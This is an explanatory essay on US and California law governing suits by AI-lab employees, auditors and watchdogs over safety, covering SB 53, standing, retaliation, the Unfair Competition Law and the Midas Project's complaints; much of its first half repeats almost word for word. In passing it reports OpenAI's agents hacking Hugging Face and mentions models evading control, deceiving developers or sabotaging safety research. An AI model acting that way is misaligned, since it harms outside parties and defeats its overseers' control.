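# Lawsuits by individual employees and auditors against AI developers over safety

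## Who might sue, and what they could ask a court for

People who work for AI developers such as OpenAI, Google or xAI, or who test their systems from outside, sometimes come to believe that a company is taking a danger too lightly, and some consider suing. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, an individual can often sue over being punished for a warning, but seldom over the danger itself. For example, an engineer fired for reporting a skipped safety test may recover lost pay, but will rarely find a legal rule that would let a judge order the test.

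California law matters most because so many developers work in the state. The statute that comes up most often is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a kind the act lists, such as a model evading its developer's control.

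### Standing, cause of action and relief

Whether a person can sue depends on three things that people often confuse: whether they have standing, whether the law gives them a cause of action, and what the court could order.

*Davis v. Passman* (1979) shows the difference between standing, a cause of action and relief. In 1974 Otto Passman, a congressman from Louisiana, fired an aide, Shirley Davis, and wrote that the post had to go to a man. Davis sued for back pay. The appeals court accepted that the Constitution protected Davis against such discrimination, but dismissed the case because it could find no cause of action. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, and explained the distinction in a footnote. Standing is the right of a particular person to have a court hear a particular claim, usually because the defendant has harmed or threatens to harm that person. A cause of action is a legal rule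 that entitles someone to sue over given facts. It depends on whether people in the plaintiff's position may enforce the right at issue, not on how badly the plaintiff suffered. Relief is a separate question, and a plaintiff with both standing and a cause of action may still get none. Davis could no longer get the job back because Passman had left Congress, so money was the only useful remedy.

(The Court has since cut back sharply on damages suits brought directly under the Constitution, so few people could now take Davis's route. The distinctions in the footnote remain useful.)

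Standing and cause of action are confused partly for historical reasons. *A Cause of Action Anyone* (2025) recounts that until 1970, federal courts often asked only whether the plaintiff had a legal interest at stake, which amounted to asking whether there was a cause of action. The Supreme Court then made standing a separate inquiry. State courts have their own standing rules, which can be looser than the federal ones, but plaintiffs there also need a cause of action.

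When a statute creates a right, the legislature can decide who enforces it. If the statute lets private persons sue over a breach, and not only the government, it gives them a private right of action. Many statutes do not. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which Congress created mainly to protect investors. Investors could not sue to make the corporation spend its funds on protecting them; only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, could.

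California's SB 53 has a similar design. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for the penalty.

Suppose a tester at a large developer finds that colleagues released a model without an evaluation the company's framework promised. The tester's standing to sue over the missing evaluation is doubtful, because the tester has lost nothing. Even a tester with a clear injury could not sue under SB 53's penalty clause.

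If the company dismisses the tester for reporting the matter to the Attorney General, standing is easy to show, because the tester has lost a salary. The tester also has a cause of action under a section that SB 53 added to the state's Labor Code. It forbids such retaliation against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can seek damages, an injunction and attorney's fees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But the injunction is a remedy for breaches of that section (text on FindLaw), which deals with retaliation, gagging rules and channels for reporting, so even if the tester won on every point, the evaluation might still never take place.

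### Safety claims, retaliation claims and claims on a promise

A safety claim seeks to stop or correct a developer's dangerous conduct. The plaintiff might ask a judge to halt a release or to require better security for a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model). Standing is one obstacle, because a risk spread over the whole public has not yet harmed anyone in particular. Probably the larger obstacle is that the underlying law requires little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final votes, describes a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what developers must disclose about their handling of risk. So even the Attorney General, suing under SB 53, would mostly be enforcing duties to publish, to report and to follow a plan the developer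 wrote itself. People whom an AI product has already injured are in a different position, but employees and auditors are seldom among them.

A retaliation claim is a suit by someone who suffered punishment for raising a concern, and who wants a remedy for the punishment. Dismissal is the obvious case; demotion can also count. Under a whistleblower statute the plaintiff normally has to show a protected disclosure: a report whose content, recipient and good faith meet the statute's conditions. Devin Kim, an engineer who sued xAI in June 2026 over a dismissal that Kim attributes to safety complaints, wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the company's retaliatory practices broke California whistleblower law, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*

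Retaliation plaintiffs often do not have to prove the danger they reported. Under SB 53's Labor Code section, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act. That makes the claim far easier to bring than a safety claim would be, but it also means a court can find for the employee without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

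Finally, a plaintiff could sue over a promise the developer made, such as a contract that allows dismissal only for cause, a severance or share agreement, or an auditor's contract that guarantees access to a model. This claim does not require a whistleblower statute, but the promise must be legally enforceable and extend to the plaintiff. A published safety framework is a weak basis for such a claim because the developer addresses it to the public and does not normally write it into employment contracts. Broad statements of purpose are also difficult to sue on. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over the company's alleged departure from its original mission to benefit humanity, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, NDTV reported.

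### Employment at will

Retaliation claims exist largely because employment in the United States is "at will" by default. If an employee has no written contract, the employer may generally dismiss them for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) puts it. California has put the rule into statute. Under section 2922 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, either side may end a job with no specified term by giving notice to the other. Some employees have contracts that override the default. NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, notes that American companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees, while union contracts usually require cause for dismissal. An ordinary safety researcher may well have neither an individual agreement nor a union contract.

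If the rule had no exceptions, a developer could fire an employee for warning of a danger and owe nothing. The employee would have standing because they lost a job, but they would have no cause of action.

Courts have made three main exceptions to at-will employment, though not every state accepts all of them. Under the public policy exception, an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates a policy established in law, such as the employee's refusal to commit a crime. Under the implied contract exception, a handbook or a manager's assurances can count as a promise not to dismiss without cause, and the employee can sue on that promise even though nobody signed it. Some states also imply a duty of good faith, which an employer may breach by dismissing a salesperson to avoid paying a commission already earned.

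Legislatures have added exceptions sector by sector. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes beyond the 1989 act that protects government employees. Because these protections vary by sector, a person with a sincere and serious concern can still have none. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that many existing protections cover reports of violations of law, yet a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. SB 53 narrows that gap in California by making it a violation for the largest developers to depart from their published frameworks.

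*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation was a factor against speaking up in over 40% of cases. I would not treat those figures as the odds of retaliation for an employee at an AI company.

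## Who might sue, and what they could ask a court for

People who work for AI developers such as OpenAI, Google or xAI, or who test their systems from outside, sometimes consider suing because they believe a developer is taking a danger too lightly. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, an individual can often sue over being punished for giving a warning, but seldom over the danger itself. For example, an engineer fired for reporting a skipped safety test may recover lost pay, but will rarely find a legal rule that lets a judge order the test.

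California law matters most here because so many developers work in the state. The statute that comes up most often is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. A catastrophic risk, as defined in the text reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

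### Standing, cause of action and relief

Whether a person can sue depends on whether they have standing, whether the law gives them a cause of action, and what the court could order.

*Davis v. Passman* (1979) shows the difference between standing, a cause of action and relief. In 1974 Otto Passman, a congressman from Louisiana, fired an aide, Shirley Davis, and wrote that the post had to go to a man. Davis sued for back pay. The appeals court accepted that the Constitution protected Davis against this kind of discrimination, but dismissed the case because it could find no cause of action. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, and distinguished the three ideas in a footnote. Standing is the right of a particular person to have a court hear a particular claim, usually because the defendant has harmed or threatens to harm that person. A cause of action is a legal rule that entitles someone to sue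 over given facts. It depends on whether people in the plaintiff's position may enforce the right at issue, not on how badly the plaintiff suffered. Relief is a separate question, and a plaintiff with both standing and a cause of action may still receive none. Davis could no longer get the job back because Passman had left Congress, so money was the only useful remedy. The Court has since sharply limited damages suits based directly on the Constitution, and few people could now sue as Davis did, but the footnote's distinctions remain useful.

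*A Cause of Action Anyone* (2025) recounts that until 1970, federal courts often asked only whether the plaintiff had a legal interest at stake, which amounted to asking whether there was a cause of action. The Supreme Court then made standing a separate inquiry, but the two are still confused. State courts have their own standing rules, which can be looser than the federal ones, but a plaintiff there also needs a cause of action.

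When a statute creates a right, the legislature can decide who enforces it. Many statutes contain no private right of action, which is permission for private persons, and not only the government, to sue over a breach. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which Congress created mainly to protect investors. Investors could not sue to make the corporation spend its funds on protecting them; only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, could.

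California's SB 53 has a similar design. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state Attorney General may sue to collect it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

Suppose a tester at a large developer finds that colleagues released a model without an evaluation that the company's framework promised. If the tester sues over the missing evaluation, standing is doubtful because the tester has lost nothing. Even a tester with a clear injury could not use SB 53's penalty clause.

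Now suppose the tester reports the matter to the Attorney General and the company dismisses the tester for it. The tester would easily have standing, having lost a salary. There is also a cause of action, because SB 53 added a section to the state's Labor Code that forbids such retaliation against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a covered employee can seek damages, an injunction and attorney's fees. But the section, available on FindLaw, deals with retaliation, gagging rules and channels for reporting. The injunction is a remedy for breaches of those rules, so the evaluation might never take place even if the tester won on every point.

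### Safety claims, retaliation claims and claims on a promise

A safety claim asks a court to stop or correct a developer's dangerous conduct. The plaintiff might want a judge to halt a release or require better security for a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model). Standing is one obstacle, because a risk spread over the whole public has not yet harmed anyone in particular. Probably the larger obstacle is that the underlying law requires little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes a "very light-touch approach" with no particular standards for what developers must disclose about their handling of risk. So even the Attorney General, suing under SB 53, would mostly be enforcing developers' duties to publish, report and follow plans they wrote themselves. Someone whom an AI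 product has already injured is in a different position, but employees and auditors are seldom injured that way.

A retaliation claim is a suit by someone who was punished for raising a concern and wants a remedy for the punishment. Dismissal is the obvious example, but demotion can also count. Under a whistleblower statute, the plaintiff normally has to show that they made a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the statute's conditions on content, recipient and good faith. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, engineer Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026 over a dismissal that Kim attributes to safety complaints. Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the retaliation broke California law.

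Employees who sue for retaliation often do not have to prove the danger they reported. Under SB 53's Labor Code section, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act. This makes a retaliation claim far easier to bring than a safety claim would be. But it also means a court can find for the employee without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

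An employee or auditor can sue on a promise the developer made, such as a contract that allows dismissal only for cause, a severance or share agreement, or an auditor's contract that guarantees access to a model. The plaintiff does not need a whistleblower statute, but the promise must be legally enforceable and cover the plaintiff. A published safety framework is a weak basis for such a claim, because the developer addresses it to the public and does not normally write it into employment contracts. Broad statements of purpose are also hard to sue on. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over the company's alleged departure from its original mission to benefit humanity, and NDTV reported that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026.

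### Employment at will

Retaliation claims matter so much in the United States because employment there is at will by default. An employer may generally dismiss an employee who has no written contract for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", in the words of Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*. California has put the rule into statute. Under section 2922 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, either side may end a job that has no specified term by giving the other notice. A contract can override the default, but NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, notes that American companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees, while union contracts usually require cause for dismissal. An ordinary safety researcher may well have neither kind of contract.

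If the rule had no exceptions, a developer could fire an employee for warning of a danger and owe nothing. The employee would have standing to sue because they lost their job, but they would have no cause of action.

Courts have made three main exceptions to at-will employment, though not every state accepts all of them. Under the public policy exception, an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates a policy set in law, for instance because the employee refused to commit a crime. Under the implied contract exception, a handbook or a manager's assurances can amount to an enforceable promise not to dismiss without cause, even if nobody signed a contract. Some states also imply a duty of good faith, which an employer can breach by dismissing a salesperson to avoid paying a commission already earned.

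Legislatures have also added exceptions, sector by sector. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes beyond the 1989 act that protects government employees. Even so, a person with a sincere and serious concern can be left unprotected. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed to one such gap in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. Many existing protections cover reports of violations of law, but a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. SB 53 narrows that gap for the largest developers by making it a violation to depart from their published framework.

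*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation weighed against speaking up in over 40% of cases. These figures are not a reliable estimate of the odds facing an employee at an AI company, because the sample is small and case studies tend to pick up people whose stories became public. The sample probably leaves out people who raised a concern quietly and kept their jobs, as well as people who were too afraid to speak at all.

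### Why insiders and auditors matter

The public knows about a developer's practices mostly through what the developer chose or had to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index on which the major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. SB 53 has since required developers to disclose more, but they may redact trade secrets and security details, and they send their summaries of risks from models in internal use to the state's emergency office in confidence.

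Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but the office has a limited view of whether a developer has incurred any. A developer can publish a sound framework and ignore it, and the people best placed to notice work for the developer. Retaliation claims may therefore contribute to safety mainly indirectly, by making it less risky for these people to talk to someone who can act.

Outside auditors can assess a developer without relying on its goodwill towards its staff, but they usually need its cooperation. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in summer 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined internal records with OpenAI's permission and reported on the scale of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's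 commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been their technical contact, along with two colleagues. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they call a pretext.

### The possible claimants

Five groups of people might want to sue, and their legal positions differ a good deal.

- A current employee has the best footing for a retaliation claim. Covered employees can use SB 53's protection, and colleagues in other roles still have California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.
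- A former employee can sue over a dismissal or an earlier punishment, but faces a deadline and may have signed claims away on leaving. Protection for a warning first given after departure is less certain.
- A contractor sells services to the developer and usually has no employment to lose. Legislators took contractors out of SB 53's whistleblower protections, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records. They could have done otherwise: the state's rule against retaliation over false claims for public money, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 12653*, covers contractors and agents.
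- An employee of an outside auditor does have an employer, but it is the auditor. If the developer responds to a critical finding by ending the auditor's access, the loss falls first on the auditing organisation.
- An independent researcher typically has no contract with the developer beyond its terms of service. Those terms often prohibit safety research, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so the researcher may be more worried about a ban or a lawsuit from the developer than about bringing one. In March 2024 over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour.

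The table gives the usual starting position under US law, and California's in particular.

| Claimant | Safety claim | Retaliation claim | Claim on a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current employee | Seldom | Often, if the report qualifies | If a contract or assurance limits dismissal |
| Former employee | Seldom | Often, for punishment during or at the end of the job | On severance or share terms |
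| Contractor | Seldom | Not under SB 53; sometimes under other statutes | On the service contract |
| Employee of an outside auditor | Seldom | Mainly against the auditor | Usually for the auditor to bring |
| Independent researcher | Seldom | Rarely | Rarely, unless the developer promised access or a safe harbour |

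## Suing over the danger itself, without having been punished

A tester who discovers that colleagues released a model without a promised evaluation may want a judge to take the model off the market until someone runs the evaluation, even if the tester has not been punished. In federal court, this claim would probably fail for lack of standing. In California's courts, the likely causes of action either require a personal loss or leave enforcement to the Attorney General. An outside auditor who notices the missing evaluation is in much the same position.

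### The federal test

The U.S. Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies," and the Supreme Court reads those words as requiring plaintiffs to have standing. The usual statement of the test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a judgment for the plaintiff must be likely to redress it.

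In *Lujan* an environmental group challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals. They intended to return but had made no plans, and the Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not make any injury imminent. The group also relied on a clause in the Endangered Species Act that let "any person" sue over violations, but the Court held that Congress could not turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal injury.

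In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their conversations with foreigners it might target. An appeals court had ruled that a reasonable likelihood of interception was enough for standing. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, and required a harm that was "certainly impending". It reasoned that the plaintiffs would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, chose this law over its other powers, won approval from the surveillance court, succeeded in intercepting something, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had paid for flights so that they could talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The Court conceded in a footnote that it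 had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) treats either as sufficient.

The harm the tester fears depends on a similar chain of events. The model must have a dangerous capability, its safeguards must fail, someone must misuse the model (or it must act on its own), the attack must succeed, and the tester must be among the people hurt. Even if each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. A tester who resigned or moved house out of fear would have no stronger case than the plaintiffs who bought flights.

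*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits what a plaintiff can get for being exposed to a risk. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, only because their names were similar to names on the list. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 were falsely flagged only in the company's files, and the Court held, again five to four, that they could not recover damages. An imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, but a risk that never came about does not by itself justify compensation. The Court compared this to driving home ahead of a reckless driver who never hits anyone. It also confirmed that a company's breach of a statute is not in itself an injury. So if Congress passed a version of SB 53 that let anyone sue, an uninjured tester would still have trouble in federal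 court.

### Small risks and large memberships

An association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing, so a risk too small to support one person's suit might support a suit by a very large group.

The best precedent for suing over a danger itself is *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The injury it claimed was a higher risk of skin cancer for its members. The judges first dismissed the case for lack of standing, then withdrew that decision on rehearing. In their second opinion, they put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000 per person. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred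 that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule.

With 490,000 members, the arithmetic is:

- Expected cases: 490,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.45
- Chance of at least one case: 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^490,000 ≈ 91%

The second line assumes that harm to one member is independent of harm to another, which is roughly true of skin cancer but badly wrong for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an expert testifies that releasing a certain model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 1 in 200 Americans, or about 1.7 million people. Each person's added risk is again 1 in 200,000 (1/1,000 × 1/200).

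| | Methyl bromide rule | Hypothetical AI release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added risk for each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Members | 490,000 | 490,000 |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | about 91% | about 0.1% |

In the AI case there is a 99.9% chance that no member is harmed and a 0.1% chance that about 2,450 members die. A judge who counted expected victims, as the court did in *NRDC*, could find standing, but a judge who asked whether any member was likely to suffer could not. A large membership helps less as the share of people a catastrophe would affect grows. If a release added a 5% chance of killing everybody, a lone tester would face a 5% risk, and an association of any size would have the same 5% chance of losing a member.

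No court has had to choose between these two ways of counting for an AI risk, and later decisions make *NRDC* a weak precedent to rely on. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the same appeals court required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm given that increase. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer standing from the statistical likelihood that some of an association's many members would be affected. The association had to identify a member who faced the harm.

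The plaintiff also needs evidence of how large the risk is. Scientists could estimate the effect of methyl bromide from long records of ozone levels and skin cancer. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and expert estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude.

The tester's complaint also covers only part of the model's danger. If the missing evaluation had a one in ten chance of revealing the problem and getting it fixed, ordering it would remove only a tenth of the risk, or 1 in 2 million per person in the example above. The developer could add that rivals will release similar models anyway, so an order against one company would do little to reduce the risk. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) weakens this objection, because the Supreme Court held that a remedy can be enough if it reduces a risk without eliminating it. But the plaintiff in that case was a state losing coastline,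 and the Court said that states deserve special consideration.

### What California's courts would ask

The federal standing test does not bind state courts, and California's constitution does not limit its courts to cases and controversies. If a developer moves a state-law case to federal court and the judge finds no standing, the judge normally sends the case back to state court. Plaintiffs can still lose for lack of standing in California courts. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeal court held that a job applicant could not sue over a defective disclosure form because it had caused no concrete harm. The tester's larger difficulty, though, is finding a cause of action.

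SB 53 appears not to let private persons sue over the danger itself. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), where a card dealer sued over a casino's tip-sharing policy, California's Supreme Court held that a statute gives private persons a right to sue only if the legislature clearly intended it. The whistleblower part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to civil actions by covered employees and to their attorney's fees, while the part on frameworks and incident reports mentions no private plaintiff. Legislators evidently knew how to provide for private suits, and did so only for retaliation and gagging. A plaintiff might respond that the clause reserving enforcement to the Attorney General covers only civil penalties and doesn't mention injunctions, but under *Lu* that omission is not enough to create a private right to sue.

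(The penalty clause also has a gap. It applies only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause provides no penalty if it fails to.)

The act may still matter in a suit based on another law. According to the California Legislature, it does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". One such law is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" practice claim on a breach of another statute, sometimes even one that private persons cannot sue under directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking statute after Congress had repealed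 the private right to sue under it, partly because Congress had left state laws in place. A plaintiff could argue by analogy that a developer that ignores its own framework commits an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature chose a single enforcer and that private suits would undermine this choice. The plaintiff would answer that private persons can obtain only injunctions and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law, so only the Attorney General could still seek penalties under SB 53. The question is open, and the plaintiff's argument is reasonable.

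An uninjured employee would probably never reach that question. Until voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the practice, though the loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." could sue because they would not have bought them had they known that some of the parts or work were foreign. A subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false statement about its safety might qualify on the same reasoning. The tester, however, has paid nothing and knows too much about the product to have relied on the advertising.

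Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, looks better suited to a danger that threatens everyone. But under section 3493 of California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over one only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. Courts have usually taken this to mean a different kind of harm from the public's, not just more of it. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1971), people with allergies and breathing problems sued over emissions from a nearby factory and lost, because everyone in the area breathed the same air. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), the court let a child sue over smoke in the outdoor areas of an apartment complex that had made her asthma worse. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, could easily show a special injury. The tester would fail under either decision, because everyone else shares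 the same fear.

The Attorney General can sue without having suffered a special injury or lost money, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on claims of nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Danger alone does not support a negligence claim, because negligence requires actual harm. California allows a limited exception for people already exposed to something dangerous. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), neighbours of a landfill had drunk water containing carcinogens, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could recover the cost of medical monitoring. To recover for fear of cancer, they had to show that they would more likely than not develop it, unless the defendant had acted with malice, fraud or oppression. A missing AI evaluation probably would not count as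 this kind of exposure.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its experience shows roughly what a well-informed outsider can do without a right to sue.

The first accusation came in February 2026, over a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* called the model the first that the company was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that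 it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that two outside commentators found the wording clear and that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. A private right of action would have let a judge settle it, though probably long after the release.

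The second accusation is tied more closely to the text of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, and it covers harmful manipulation without defining tiers for it. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had published evaluations under that older policy, but according to the Midas Project, the policy has no category for loss of control. Capital's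 *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that Astra's documentation does describe real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project objects that outsiders cannot tell whether these are the measures the model's tier requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. So a missing tier does not automatically breach the framework. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, it should have published a summary. If it did not, it would have to explain how that fits with a framework that describes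 estimating this risk. The Midas Project's case therefore seems stronger on the summary than on the missing tier, but a court would need to see the internal records to decide it.

The group can publicise its analysis and, like anyone else, write to the Attorney General. SB 53's official channel for the public is less useful here. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but it is required to review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. A missing document is also not a critical safety incident, a term that covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

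The Midas Project's best hope of a suit is probably the Unfair Competition Law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that such staff time can count as lost "money or property" if the practice threatens a mission the organisation already had and the spending is not preparation for the lawsuit. The Midas Project could try to show that OpenAI's omissions forced its staff to spend hours finding out what the company should have published. OpenAI would answer that checking companies' compliance is the group's ordinary work. Even if a judge accepted the group's argument, the group would still need to establish that its claim can borrow SB 53. Its chances would be worse in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court held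 in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against a practice.

An individual employee could not use the *Aetna* argument, because it depends on an organisation's mission and budget. But SB 53 gives covered employees one advantage over the Midas Project by protecting them from retaliation for making a qualifying report to the Attorney General.

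### Is a safety framework a contract?

If no statute helps, the tester might argue that the developer broke a promise. A California contract requires a sufficiently definite promise, the other party's agreement, and consideration, meaning something given in exchange.

Most of the wording in published frameworks is too vague to be a specific promise. OpenAI's framework is meant to "document our current technical and organizational processes". OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, so an auditor could not rely on the framework to demand access. A firmer sentence states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels without further measures to reduce them, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. A plaintiff would have to prove that the company released a model it had judged too dangerous, or at least that it never made the judgement.

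The framework also has no obvious counterparty. OpenAI published it to meet legal requirements, and nobody gave anything in return. Gallagher recounts that the major American developers promised world leaders at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that they would keep to their safety frameworks. These were political commitments, and a company's employees were not parties to them. (A charity's stated purposes can bind those who run it without any exchange, but that is a matter of trust law.)

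An employee has a somewhat better argument than an outsider, because courts sometimes treat a company policy as part of the bargain with its staff. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers it would find them other jobs if theirs were eliminated, so long as its business plans did not materially change. The California Supreme Court accepted that such a policy could be a contract, with the managers' continued work as consideration. But the managers lost, because the Court held by four votes to three that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned. An employee suing over a safety framework would also have a weaker claim to a contract than the managers did, because their policy concerned their own jobs, while a safety framework does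 not set out what a tester will receive for working there.

Developers change their frameworks unilaterally. When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it called the policy a "voluntary framework". Gallagher writes that the new version dropped Anthropic's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Gallagher considers that document much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Midas Project is a critic of the company, not a neutral judge, but Anthropic does have two separate documents, and OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. The more demanding document, which a plaintiff may want to enforce, is usually the voluntary one.

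SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without anyone's consent, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act is unclear on whether the old version binds the developer until the new one is published.

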